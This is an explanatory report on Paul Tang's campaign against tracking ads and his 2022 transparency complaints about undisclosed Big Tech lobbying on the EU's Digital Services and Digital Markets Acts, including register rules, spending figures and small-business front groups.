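# Paul Tang's criticism of Big Tech lobbying on EU digital laws

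## Paul Tang, the EU's digital laws and the rules on lobbying

Paul Tang is a Dutch economist and Social Democrat who, as a member of the European Parliament (MEP), accused some of the largest US technology companies of disguising part of their lobbying on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. He said they had worked through organisations that claimed to speak for small firms. These companies are known as Big Tech, a term that usually covers Google, Apple, Meta (Facebook until 2021), Amazon and Microsoft. The EU adopted both acts in 2022, and in October of that year Tang took his complaint to the office that keeps the EU's register of lobbyists. He had taken a side in the dispute over the acts well before he complained about his opponents' lobbying methods.

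Tang, born in 1967, worked at the Dutch government's economic planning bureau from 1995 to 2005 and received a doctorate in economics in 2000. He sat in the Dutch lower house for the Labour Party from 2007 to 2010, and in the European Parliament from 1 July 2014 to 15 July 2024, where he chaired the subcommittee on tax. At the end of May 2024 he became first deputy mayor of Almere, a city east of Amsterdam. Someone else now holds that post, but Tang is still on the city's executive. The Municipality of Almere's *Municipal executive* page lists him as alderperson for Housing and Spatial Development. The parties behind that executive signed their coalition agreement, the Municipality of Almere's *Almere vooruit* (2026), on 30 June 2026.

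### The laws and how the EU makes them

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. The strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess the risks their services create and act to reduce them.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with market power by setting rules in advance for "gatekeepers", companies whose services a great many businesses use to reach their customers. A gatekeeper may not, for instance, rank its own products above rivals' in search results.

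The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, imposes duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

All three began as proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Before it proposes a law, the Commission holds public consultations and studies the likely effects. The basic choices are still open at this stage, and lobbyists answer the consultations and try to meet commissioners, their personal staff and senior officials.

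The proposal then goes to the Parliament and to the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. In the Parliament, one committee takes the lead and appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position and later defends it in negotiations. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur to follow the proposal, and other committees may submit opinions, with rapporteurs and shadows of their own. Committee members table amendments, often hundreds of them, and a lobbyist can offer an MEP wording that is ready to table. In the Council, national officials go through the text line by line, so lobbyists also approach ministries in the national capitals. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council then settle their differences in closed meetings known as trilogues, in which the Commission also takes part. Outsiders can still lobby at that point, but only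 if they know who is negotiating and what is in the current draft. Both institutions then vote on the result.

### Tang's part in the two acts

Tang was shadow rapporteur for the economic committee's October 2021 opinion on the DMA, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Paul TANG related to 2020/0374(COD)*, a compilation of Parliament records that also lists 238 amendments and two plenary speeches by him. The lead rapporteur was the German Christian Democrat Andreas Schwab, and Stéphanie Yon-Courtin drafted the committee's opinion, according to the European Parliament's *Ontwerpverslag over het voorstel voor een verordening van het Europees Parlement* (2021). Some of Tang's amendments went far beyond the Commission's text. He wanted to ban gatekeepers from combining users' personal data from different services, whereas the Commission wanted to require them to ask users first. He also wanted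 to stop any company that had been a gatekeeper for more than two years from making acquisitions, unless it could show that the deal clearly did not harm competition.

Tang's clearest formal role on the DSA came before the law was proposed. In July 2020 he drafted the European Parliament's *Avis de la commission des libertés civiles* (2020), the civil liberties committee's advice on what the law should contain. Some biographical accounts also call him the only Dutch negotiator on the act itself. The European Parliament's (2021) draft report, issued that May, lists Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, as lead rapporteur and three other MEPs as rapporteurs for the advising committees, but not Tang. The title page of such a report leaves out shadow rapporteurs, so he may have been one for his group in one of those committees. Parltrack's *99 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/0361(COD)*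 shows that he proposed changes to the text in the economic, civil liberties and internal market committees.

### "Biting through"

The Commission published both proposals on 15 December 2020. Tang thought they were too weak and soon afterwards explained why in *Biting through*, an article for the website of the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a Social Democratic think tank.

His argument starts with the personal data people give up to use free services such as Google Search or WhatsApp, including what they look for, where they go, and even their mood and health. The companies use this data to decide what each person sees, which holds that person's attention for longer and gives the companies more advertising to sell. According to Tang, advertising brought in 99% of Facebook's turnover and 86% of Google's, and the two firms together were responsible for half of all online ads.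 Publishers lose out because a newspaper no longer has the exclusive right to show advertising to its readers. Hidden Google trackers, which Tang says are on 86% of all websites, let advertisers follow those readers elsewhere. The platforms' advertising income also lets them buy small competitors or squeeze them out.

Tang welcomed parts of the proposals, including more openness about personalised ads, a ban on self-preferencing in search results and higher fines. But he objected that Big Tech could keep buying competitors, at a time when the US competition authority was trying to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He also objected that companies could go on collecting data to sell personalised ads as before. He wanted the EU to restrict such ads, if not ban them.

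The article does not mention lobbying. Tang attributes the weak proposals to a lack of nerve, saying that the two commissioners in charge, Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, "did not dare to bite through". Parltrack's list of his formal questions to the Commission, *37 Written questions of Paul TANG*, runs from 2020 to 2024. It includes questions on Big Tech's acquisitions, free cloud credits and Meta's plan to make users pay for privacy, but none of the titles concerns lobbying by technology companies.

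### Does advertising work without tracking?

Tang argued partly on economic grounds, writing that studies show non-personalised advertising to be "much more effective and efficient", but he named no study. His one example was Ster, the organisation that sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcaster, NPO, which he mistakenly called the national broadcaster itself. He wrote that Ster's revenue rose after it gave up personalised ads.

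Van Bentheim, the manager of Ster's online team, confirms the rise in an account that shows how unusual the circumstances were. In spring 2018, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, NPO began to let visitors refuse advertising cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a browser, without losing access to its programmes. Only one visitor in ten accepted them, and Ster lost 90% of the online space it could sell. It started to sell ads without cookies at half the usual price, sold out of online video within two months, and gradually raised its price to 75% of the old level. In 2019 it ran campaigns in two halves, one with cookies and one without, and concluded that advertisers did not need cookie data to get good results. It also learned to use descriptions and subtitles to match ads to the subject of a programme. This is contextual advertising,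 in which the ad depends on the page or video rather than on who is looking at it. Ster dropped advertising cookies altogether on 1 January 2020, and its online revenue grew that year despite the pandemic.

One publisher did well without tracking, but this does not show that untracked ads work better in general. Ster was describing a product it sold, so it had an interest in reporting good results. Nine in ten of its visitors had refused cookies, so much of the gain may have come from filling space that it could no longer sell with tracking. Some of it came from cutting out intermediaries, who had taken a share of each campaign's budget. NPO's programmes were also attractive enough for advertisers to buy space even when Ster could not tell them how many people had seen their ads, and few small websites could count on that.

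Ster's contextual advertising online also had no long run. The government barred Ster from most commercial advertising online from 2021, and commercial banners returned only in October 2024, according to *Impact van wijziging Ster reclamebeleid op de Nederlandse advertentiemarkt*, a study by Witteman, Elsenburg and colleagues for the Dutch education ministry. They expect the banners to add one to two million euros to Ster's revenue, in a national digital advertising market worth 3.9 billion euros in 2024, of which foreign companies held 80%. The advertisers they surveyed cared most about reaching their target group, which is the main selling point of tracking, though contextual ads can also do it up to a point.

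Most of the other evidence comes from parties to the argument. In October 2021 the Greens in the Parliament presented a study they had commissioned, which put the return on a euro of advertising at about 30% with tracking and 85% with contextual ads (Agence Europe, *DSA, Greens/EFA fuel debate over ban on targeted online advertising*). Against a ban, *The future of ads regulation in the EU* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, says digital advertising lets small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) reach a global audience and compete with bigger brands at a modest cost.

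The Dutch government has declined to choose. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament, responds to a report by the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body on technology and society. The report found that existing rules had brought no structural change in tracking, and it urged politicians to seriously consider contextual ads or paid services. The government answered that a ban would affect SMEs that use personalised ads to find customers and might push websites towards paywalls, and that the size of these effects was unknown. Five years after "Biting through", Tang's strong claim remains unproven, but Ster's experience supports the weaker claim that a publisher can earn money from ads without tracking its readers.

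### The Tracking-free Ads Coalition

Supporters of a ban also had arguments besides the economic one. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, pointed out that advertisers had been able to target people classed as "Jew haters" and exclude others by race. BEUC, the European consumer federation, also warned of disinformation, fraud and identity theft. Both joined the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, which Tang helped found in late January 2021.

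Nineteen MEPs from the Social Democrats, the liberal Renew Europe, the Greens and The Left started the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, according to Paul Tang's *Broad support for strictly regulating tracking ads*. Those groups did not include the centre-right European People's Party, then the largest in the Parliament. By September 2021 more than 40 organisations had joined the coalition as backers, including the security company Avast and the email provider Tutanota, according to Security Boulevard's *Avast joins Tracking-free Ads Coalition* (2021).

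Its members pledged to "strictly regulate" the use of personal data for advertising, which left room for disagreement about a complete ban. Tang's own proposals had also varied. In June 2020 he asked for a gradual prohibition of personalised ads, starting with minors, according to Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2019(INL)*. The civil liberties committee's opinion a month later was milder. It called for strict limits "without harming SMEs", beginning with a ban on ads based on people's behaviour across different services. That October, the full Parliament asked the Commission to look into a phase-out leading to a ban, according to the European Parliament's *The EU must set the standards for regulating online platforms, say MEPs*. After the Commission proposed the DSA, one of Tang's amendments would have allowed only contextual ads.

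The Markup's *Is Momentum Shifting Toward a Ban on Behavioral Advertising* (February 2022) reported that the push for a total ban had failed. The final DSA bans online platforms from targeting personalised ads at minors or basing them on sensitive personal data, but leaves other tracking ads legal. Campaigners including the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club have since renewed the call for a full ban.

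Tang's website named Google, Facebook and Amazon as the companies that his side's amendment would hurt. When he accused the same three of improper lobbying in 2022, they had kept most of what he had tried to take from them. Whether he was right depends on what the EU's rules required lobbyists to disclose, not on his motives.

### The Transparency Register

Those rules centre on the Transparency Register, a database that the Parliament, the Council and the Commission run together. Organisations that sign up must state whose interests they represent, which EU laws they are trying to influence and what resources they devote to it, and must update their entry every year. The register held 12,425 entries at the end of 2022, according to the Transparency Register Management Board's *Annual report on the functioning of the Transparency Register 2022*.

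An agreement of May 2021 made the register "mandatory", but in a limited sense. Nobody has to register in order to lobby. Registration is instead the condition for certain kinds of access:

- Commissioners, their personal staff and the Commission's directors-general may meet only registered lobbyists, and the Commission publishes these meetings. In 2022 there were 4,416 with commissioners or their staff and 686 with directors-general.
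- The Parliament gives long-term access badges only to registered organisations, and speakers at committee hearings must be on the register. Some 8,600 people held an active accreditation in 2022.
- In the Council, the condition covers meetings with the most senior officials of its secretariat. A member state's ambassadors to the EU apply it only while their country chairs the Council and in the six months before.

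In 2022, these rules largely did not cover individual MEPs. The Parliament recommended, but did not require, that they meet only registered lobbyists. Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to publish their meetings on the files they handled, while publication was voluntary for other MEPs. In September 2023, the Parliament extended the duty to publish such meetings to all MEPs.

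Everyone on the register accepts a code of conduct, and two of its points are relevant to Tang's complaints. Point (b) obliges lobbyists to name the clients or members they represent, and point (f) covers the accuracy and completeness of the information in their entries. An association that speaks for small firms but is funded by large companies could breach both points. In 2022, the Transparency Register Management Board noted "a growing concern" about the interests behind organisations, and listed affiliation, membership and sponsorship among the things an entry must disclose.

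Anyone can send a complaint with supporting evidence to the register's secretariat, which had ten full-time staff in 2022. The secretariat first asks the organisation to explain or correct its entry. It can suspend a registration during an investigation, as it did in 2022 with registrants based in Russia. If an organisation breaks the code, the secretariat can remove it from the register, ending the access that registration brings, but it cannot impose fines.

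In practice the secretariat has preferred correction to punishment. It received 65 complaints in 2022, up from 29 the year before, and accepted 55 of them as within its remit. It closed 44 by the end of the year after the organisations cooperated, and it imposed no formal sanctions. In September 2022 two groups that research corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne, sent in a list of 431 entries that they suspected had inflated spending figures or the wrong category. Only 3% were correct. Organisations satisfactorily corrected 59%, and the secretariat removed the remaining 38% from the register.

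## The lobbying on the DSA and DMA, 2020 to 2022

In August 2021, while MEPs were working on both proposals, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021). The report identified 612 companies and business associations that lobbied the EU on digital policy, and put their combined spending at more than €97 million a year. By that measure, technology had become the biggest-spending lobby in Brussels, ahead of pharmaceuticals, fossil fuels, finance and chemicals.

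Ten firms accounted for about a third of the total. Google declared €5.75 million, Facebook €5.5 million, Microsoft €5.25 million, Apple €3.5 million, Huawei €3 million and Amazon €2.75 million, while IBM, Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone declared €1.75 million each. The five Big Tech companies' combined spending rose from €7.3 million in 2013 to almost €23 million by 2021.

### What the €97 million covers

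In April 2021, Bank and colleagues downloaded 1,277 Transparency Register entries from companies that had listed the digital economy among their interests. They kept the companies that sell digital technology or services, leaving out publishers, broadcasters, and most banks and consultancies. They then used a Forbes ranking and the membership lists of the main trade associations to add firms their search had missed.

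Most registrants declare a range rather than an exact sum. The researchers used the bottom of each range, except in the lowest bracket, where they took the middle. They had no spending figure for 102 of the organisations, most of which were not on the register at all. They also excluded the spending of 69 companies that work mainly in other sectors, such as Bayer. The €97 million therefore comes from at most 510 of the 612 organisations, and it is a cautious estimate of what the industry declared.

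The figure includes everything these organisations spent on lobbying the EU institutions, not just their spending on the campaign against the DSA and the DMA. Registrants do not break their spending down by law.

The two groups have since repeated their count, arriving at €113 million for 2023 and €151 million in October 2025, with Meta alone above €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. A count from June 2026 gives €73 million, but it covers only large technology companies, whereas the €151 million covers the whole industry, including its many smaller firms, so the lower figure does not mean that spending has halved. A closer comparison is probably the €67 million that Peoples Dispatch gives for Big Tech in 2024, in an account of the largest corporate lobbyists from all sectors.

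### How far to trust the figures

Lobbyists declare all these sums themselves. Bank and colleagues acknowledge that the register's staff do very few checks, that the figures can be one or two years old, and that companies often leave out their lobbying of national governments on EU laws.

In 2022 the secretariat checked 431 register entries and found only 3% correct. The two groups had picked out entries that seemed wrong, often because the spending looked too high, so the result does not give an error rate for the whole register, let alone for technology firms. Big Tech companies, by contrast, are suspected of declaring too little.

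Amazon is the clearest case of under-reporting. At the end of 2023, the two groups and SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, complained that the company was understating its lobbying budget. Amazon then raised its declared spending from €2.75 million to at least €4.5 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *We won*. The register also showed that Amazon had paid 20 consultancies between €2.1 million and €3.1 million in 2023, so their fees alone could have used up the budget it first declared. The correction added at least €1.75 million to the industry's total without showing that Amazon had lobbied more, and some of the total's rise from €113 million to €151 million may likewise come from better reporting.

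Advertising is another large gap in the declared lobbying budgets. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024), a peer-reviewed study of the DSA negotiations, reports that Facebook spent almost €7 million on newspaper advertisements about the two laws in Germany in the first nine months of 2021. That is more than it declared for a full year of lobbying in Brussels. Amazon spent over €8 million on advertisements in German newspapers that year, though partly to answer criticism of working conditions in its warehouses. The declared budgets are best read as the minimum the companies spent to influence policy.

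### Who met the lawmakers

Bank and colleagues counted 271 meetings from late 2019 to mid-2021 between lobbyists and the top level of the Commission on the DSA, the DMA and related competition questions. Companies and their associations had 202 of them, and consumer organisations, trade unions and other non-governmental organisations had 52.

Three-quarters of the contacts were with business, but companies did not all want the same rules. Google had nine meetings, Facebook and BEUC had seven each, the media group Schibsted had six, and Spotify had five. Spotify wanted tough rules for the big US platforms, as long as it did not have to follow them itself. Hotels and small online retailers also asked for strong rules because they feared the platforms' market power.

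Corporate Europe Observatory counted 613 lobbying "encounters" with MEPs on the DSA, the figure usually cited for the Parliament. The count appeared in *Corporate lobbying undermined the EU’s push to ban surveillance ads* (2022), published two days before the plenary vote that January. An MEP meeting three lobby groups at once counted as three encounters, but Agence Europe reported the total as a number of meetings. To find the encounters, Corporate Europe Observatory searched MEPs' published meetings for keywords linked to the DSA. Its notes give January 2020 as the starting date, but the average it reports, 1.7 a day, fits only the period after the Commission's proposal of December 2020.

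Google appears 23 times in this count, more than any other lobbyist. Facebook appears 16 times, Amazon 15 and Microsoft 12. Together the four companies account for only 66 encounters, or 11%. Three trade associations that represent them, including IAB for online advertising, add another 20. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that Big Tech "easily dominated" is therefore true of the ranking but not of the total. The real numbers were certainly higher, since many MEPs did not publish their meetings even when the Parliament's rules required it.

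### Tang's own use of the figures

Tang based his case on Big Tech's lobbying methods, while the spending totals come from the campaign groups. In 2023 Computable, a Dutch IT news site, quoted him as saying that Big Tech's huge lobbying budgets had drawn criticism for some time, but its new and murky methods had received no attention. His tweet about the October 2022 complaints, reproduced in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*, attacks "fake lobby groups" and does not mention money.

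Tang came closest to giving his own figure for the lobbying in January 2022, after the Parliament had voted on the DSA. In a statement for People vs Big Tech's *MEPs Stand Up to Big Tech with Significant DSA Vote*, he called the companies' campaign "worth millions of euros". This was vague but plausible, given what Facebook alone had spent on newspaper ads. A much larger figure, €69.4 billion, appears in a letter that Tang and other MEPs sent to Europe's 100 biggest advertisers, but it does not measure lobbying. According to *Time for big companies to take responsibility*, published by Tang's party, the PvdA, it is what companies spent on digital advertising in Europe in 2020.

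More than a year before Tang and his colleagues made their complaints, Bank and fellow researchers had named two associations that claimed to speak for small firms or startups while taking money from Big Tech. Tang was therefore not quite right that the methods had escaped notice.

### The small-business campaigns

Google had settled on its message before the Commission published its DSA and DMA proposals. In October 2020 the French weekly *Le Point* obtained an internal Google paper on how to fight the new rules. Google planned to argue, among other things, that the DSA threatened benefits for consumers and businesses. It had also paid for a study by the think tank ECIPE, which estimated that the rules would cost the EU about €85 billion in GDP. Nobody outside the Commission could yet know what the rules would be, and Tommaso Valletti, the Commission's former chief competition economist,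 called the study "ridiculous".

Because the Commission had promised to help small firms, they were useful allies to the largest tech companies. A briefing for Vestager before a meeting with Facebook in early 2020 described the DSA as a way to give smaller businesses legal clarity and a level playing field. That argument was much weaker if small businesses themselves objected. Gorwa and colleagues describe how the largest companies put significant resources into groups that could raise such objections.

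Allied for Startups had existed since about 2014 but became far more active in 2020, when it issued ten press releases on the planned laws. It later commissioned research and held events with officials. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple all funded it, and Google's leaked paper mentioned the group's work on the DSA. Its campaign page, *The importance of targeted advertising for startup ecosystems in Europe*, collected testimonials from people in the startup world under the line "You didn't hear it from us" and warned that banning or severely limiting targeted ads would undercut startups' ability to launch and grow.

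The Coalition for Digital Ads, sometimes called the Coalition for Digital Ads of SMEs, came later and dealt more directly with advertising. Members and partners of the association SME Connect set it up in November 2021, two months before the Parliament's vote. Amazon, Alibaba, Meta, Google and Uber funded SME Connect through a programme for "friends" of small business.

In February 2022, during the trilogues, the Coalition for Digital Ads sent out a letter, *The Digital Services Act and its impact on European SMEs* (2022). It argued that many small firms used targeted ads to find customers in other EU countries whom they could not otherwise afford to reach, and it dismissed contextual advertising as inefficient. It asked for clearer definitions of behavioural advertising and of "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. It also opposed heavy identity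 checks on traders, which it said would strengthen the position of big companies. The secretary general of the Taxpayers Association of Europe, a member of the coalition, signed the letter.

The letter names SME Connect but none of the technology companies that support it. A recipient would have had to look up SME Connect's supporters to learn about money from Google or Meta. Allied for Startups, by contrast, listed its corporate funders on its website. According to Bank and colleagues, the companies themselves began to disclose their ties to such associations only under public pressure.

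A third group, the Connected Commerce Council, made the same argument about the DMA. Its *Small Business Group Criticises Digital Markets Act Amendment* (2021) attacked a proposal by the Greens to ban targeted advertising. The group argued that big brands are already well known and can pay for mass advertising, whereas small firms need a cheap way to find the few people who might buy from them. It said Google and Facebook would survive a ban, but a small hotel in Greece might not. The council described itself as a global organisation with more than 1,800 small European businesses among its members, and its partners included Google and Amazon.

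In May 2021 the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, held a discussion with Apple on how the DMA would affect small firms. The speakers included Allied for Startups and ACT, an association of app developers, both of which received funding from Apple. The event was closed to non-members, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not attend.

The argument about small firms had some basis, since small advertisers do use targeted ads and some signed the letters. But these groups could not show that small firms as a whole agreed with them. Campaigners on the other side commissioned their own poll, in which YouGov questioned 617 leaders of small and medium-sized firms in Germany and France. Three in four thought tracking ads undermined privacy and other human rights, according to Amnesty International's *Don’t let Big Tech fool you small businesses don’t want surveillance advertising* (2022).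 More than two-thirds felt they had no choice but to advertise with Google and Facebook.

The poll undermines the impression that small firms were content with the system and wanted the EU to leave it alone. It does not address the question the lobby groups raised, because a business owner may dislike tracking and still lose customers if it stops. Firms that feel they have no alternative to Google and Facebook could even lose the most at first.

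### Ads aimed at the lawmakers

Some of the campaign reached officials through targeted ads, the kind of advertising in dispute. In January 2022 MEPs and officials complained that ads from technology lobby groups were filling their Twitter feeds, according to *Google in last-ditch lobbying attempt to influence incoming EU tech rules*, a *Financial Times* report republished by *The Irish Times*. IAB Europe, the European branch of the online advertising association, used Twitter and the trade press to oppose a ban on targeted ads. A policy adviser at the Parliament wrote that one such ad targeted EU officials with false information and was barely recognisable as an ad.

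Gorwa and colleagues found signs that Meta and Amazon aimed ads at people who resembled the followers of two *Politico* journalists known for critical coverage of the industry, and at users in Belgium whom the platforms had classed as interested in politics or government policy. Amazon said in its ads, for example, that it had helped many small businesses prosper. The companies did not try to mobilise the wider public, and the researchers found no notifications or banners urging ordinary users to oppose the DSA.

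This is good evidence that the companies sought out people involved in EU policy, but weaker evidence that they targeted MEPs by name. An audience of Belgian users interested in politics includes many people who have never worked for the Parliament.

Tang raised the subject again in November 2023, this time as a security issue. He led a group of MEPs who asked the Commission how it would assess the extent to which online ads target political decision-makers, according to Agence Europe's *Targeted advertising, MEPs question Commission on possible measures to protect data*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had just published two reports on real-time bidding, the automated auctions in which advertisers compete to show an ad to a particular person. The council warned that foreign countries were using the data that platforms share in those auctions.

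### What became of the advertising rules

In January 2022 the Parliament voted for a ban on using sensitive personal data to target ads, and for a rule that platforms must give fair access to users who turn targeted ads off. A full ban on tracking ads did not pass. Lobbying then shifted to the national governments.

That April, Corporate Europe Observatory published a report on these last months. It described how Google opposed bans on behavioural tracking and on tracking minors, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up last-minute lobbying efforts*. Corporate Europe Observatory also quoted an email in which Google told Swedish officials that the Parliament's text moved "in a dangerous direction" by letting non-profit organisations study platforms' data. Google said this would put users' privacy at risk. Spotify, a European company, lobbied to keep exceptions for trade secrets.

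The final DSA bans targeting ads with sensitive data, which according to the law firm Freshfields includes ethnicity, political beliefs, sexual orientation and health. It also bans targeted advertising to minors and requires platforms to be more open with users about advertising. The largest platforms and search engines have additional duties.

The final law can be seen as a victory for the lobbyists when compared with Tang's demand to allow only contextual advertising, because the companies kept most of their business. But it is stricter than the Commission's original proposal, which had offered little more on advertising than transparency, and it includes the protection of minors that Google had resisted.

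Corporate Europe Observatory, citing unnamed sources in the Parliament, attributes the failure of the full ban mainly to corporate lobbying. But its account also names publishers, retailers and advertising firms among the leaders of the opposition, so Big Tech was not solely responsible. The largest group in the Parliament had also stayed out of Tang's coalition from the start. Some of the lobbying may even have backfired. Schwab, who led the Parliament's work on the DMA, said Google's push came "a little too late" to have much effect, and an assistant involved in the talks told the *Financial Times* that it had become hard to justify putting anything from Google in the law.

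Gorwa and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish whether the lobbying worked. The consultation on the two laws alone drew 2,863 responses, and the final bargaining took place behind closed doors. Even a complete record of every participant's views would not show which meeting or advertisement had changed those views. They also caution that groups which monitor lobbying tend to report the cases where companies seem to have won. Tang's complaints did not depend on whether the lobbying worked, because the register's code of conduct requires lobbyists to be open about whom they represent.

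## The 2022 complaints against Google, Meta, Amazon and five lobby groups

Tang first raised the matter in a letter to the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, in 2022, soon after the EU had approved the DSA and the DMA. Two other Social Democrats signed it: Christel Schaldemose, who had led the Parliament's work on the DSA, and the German MEP René Repasi. They alleged that large technology companies had paid for several campaigns without disclosing the money or entering the campaigns in the Transparency Register, according to Techzine's *Big tech ‘shadow lobbying’ under fire in European Parliament*. They wrote that shell organisations were impersonating the official representatives of groups such as SMEs while promoting their funders' interests, and called this "outrageous".

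The three MEPs asked for an investigation and for the suspension of every group that had broken the transparency rules. Tang also wanted the EU to find out whether the campaigns had worked. Registration is not compulsory for lobbying as such, so Techzine overstates the rules when it says the law required the campaigns to register. A letter to Metsola also could not start the register's own procedure. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which contains the register's rules, requires a complaint to the secretariat about a named organisation on the register to start that procedure.

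### Eight targets, nine complaints

The same three MEPs filed such complaints on 13 October 2022, a date given in L'Indipendente's *Google, Meta e Amazon accusate di fare lobby occulta nell’UE*. Press reports list eight targets because they count organisations, but there were nine complaints, two of them about Google. Some coverage, such as Ziare Live's *Big tech firms hid lobbying efforts, European Parliament says*, wrongly attributed the accusation to the Parliament, which had taken no position.

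According to Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, the MEPs accused the three companies of giving small-business groups money and instructions, and the groups of hiding those ties. They also accused two larger trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and IAB Europe, of approaching lawmakers for a campaign called Targeting Startups, which was not on the register. Tang called this "foul play" because lobbyists have to identify themselves.

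| Accused | Charge | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Funded and instructed small-business groups without disclosing it | It had declared its partnership |
| Amazon | The same | It did not work with the Connected Commerce Council in Europe |
| Meta | The same | No individual reply in Techzine or L'Indipendente |
| CCIA and IAB Europe | Approached lawmakers on behalf of the unregistered Targeting Startups | They had only joined public statements |
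| SME Connect and Allied for Startups | Posed as official representatives of small firms while promoting Big Tech's interests | They were on the register |
| Connected Commerce Council | The same | No individual reply in Techzine or L'Indipendente |

### How well the replies hold up

The Connected Commerce Council's register entry gives some support to Google's reply. The entry, reproduced in *Connected Commerce Council (3C)* on LobbyFacts, a website that republishes register data, lists Google as a sponsor until 1 May 2022. But this version dates from 2023 or later, so it does not show what an MEP could have read in the entry while the Parliament was working on the two laws.

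An earlier inquiry into the council closed in June 2022. By then the council had stopped lobbying on EU policy, on the same day that Google's sponsorship ended. The entry does not explain either decision, and the closing of the inquiry does not settle whether the council had been open about Google earlier. But with the inquiry closed and the lobbying over, the council had little to lose from the October complaint. Its declared EU lobbying had also been very small, at less than €10,000 in the year to March 2022, with one person working a tenth of full time and no access badge for the Parliament.

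Amazon's answer was narrow and did not address SME Connect, which it also funded. The Tech Transparency Project's *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries* lists Amazon, Facebook and Google as members of the council's "Partner Council", whose members gave its programmes "general support". Amazon could have supported the council in the United States without being involved in its European work, and the council's EU entry does not mention Amazon. But money given for general support can help pay for an organisation's work anywhere.

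CCIA and IAB Europe had a better defence if they only signed public statements under their own names, because readers could see who was behind them. Public statements can still fall under the rules, because the European Union's agreement counts open letters, communication campaigns and "grassroots initiatives" as lobbying when they aim to influence EU law. If either association also contacted MEPs on behalf of Targeting Startups, it had to say so. The MEPs could not have complained about Targeting Startups itself, since it was not on the register.

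SME Connect and Allied for Startups were right that they were registered, but this does not answer the charge. Registration brings no "recognition, approval or accreditation", according to the April 2024 version of the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*. An entry can also be wrong. In October 2025, LobbyControl (2025) reported that Allied for Startups had under-reported its lobbying budget for years and had been forced to correct its entry. That was a separate complaint about the group's spending, not its funders. Allied for Startups had a stronger case on its funders than its reply suggested, because it listed them on its website.

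Meta's position is the least clear. L'Indipendente reports that the accused companies denied any involvement and said they fully supported the EU's transparency rules, but it does not quote Meta or say which groups the denial covered. Georg Riekeles, in the European Policy Centre's *EU ethics reform*, separately accused Meta of leaving large advertising campaigns out of its register entry.

### The obstruction argument

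Tang based his legal case against the companies on the register's code of conduct, which a company accepts when it registers. The code forbids companies to obstruct the register, and Tang argued that a company does so when it has others lobby for it without declaring them.

The starting point is sound, since Google, Meta and Amazon were all registered.

No point of the code mentions obstructing the register. Point (g) comes closest. It requires registrants to respect "the relevant publicly available rules, codes and guidelines" of the EU institutions and to avoid obstructing their application. The register's rules are public and the institutions made them, so Tang's reading that the code bans obstruction is possible. But if point (g) covers the register's own rules, anyone who breaks another point of the code also breaks point (g), which makes much of the rest of the code unnecessary.

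The claim about undeclared lobbying depends on the company's relationship with the group. The agreement defines a client as someone who has a contract with an intermediary to lobby for them, and it requires both sides to be on the register and declare the relationship. Google would therefore have had to declare hiring SME Connect to lobby against limits on targeted ads, but merely paying it a yearly contribution would not have made Google a client. The MEPs alleged that the companies gave instructions as well as money, which would bring the relationship closer to that of client and intermediary, but Techzine gives no example of an instruction.

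The rules are less clear about sponsors who are not clients. Registrants must list the entities with which they are "affiliated", a word the agreement does not define. However, its preamble refers to "influence exercised through financial support and sponsorship", and in its report on 2022 the register's management board included sponsorship among the things to disclose. Under the more explicit guidance of April 2024, registrants should list organisations that they sponsor in connection with lobbying, and disclose sponsorship that is likely to mean coordinated lobbying. That supports Tang's view of what the rules are for, but this version of the guidance was issued after he complained.

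The preamble also contains a passage that helps the companies. It treats work a member does exclusively on behalf of an association as the association's own activity, so the member does not have to report it too. This makes sense for an ordinary trade association, whose members are known, but less sense when a group presents itself as the voice of small firms and the reader has no reason to suspect that Google is involved.

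The financial rules leave another gap. A registrant that does not represent commercial interests must name anyone who gives it more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its budget, but business associations do not have to. The Connected Commerce Council was registered as a business association, and its entry shows "None declared" under major contributions, although it names Google as a sponsor elsewhere. An association of small firms could therefore get most of its money from one large company without having to state the amount.

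Against the small-business groups, the MEPs could rely on points (b) and (f) instead of the obstruction argument. These points require registrants to name the interests they represent and give accurate information, and they are a firmer basis than point (g). Point (f) also covers information that registrants provide later, while lobbying, so a letter that presents a funded campaign as the view of small firms could breach it even if the register entry is correct.

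However, the secretariat closes a complaint based mainly on point (f) if the organisation corrects the problem within 20 working days of hearing about the complaint. For other breaches, the secretariat must first investigate and write a report, and it can then issue a formal warning. This may be one reason to accuse the companies of obstruction, since a quick correction would not have ended the case.

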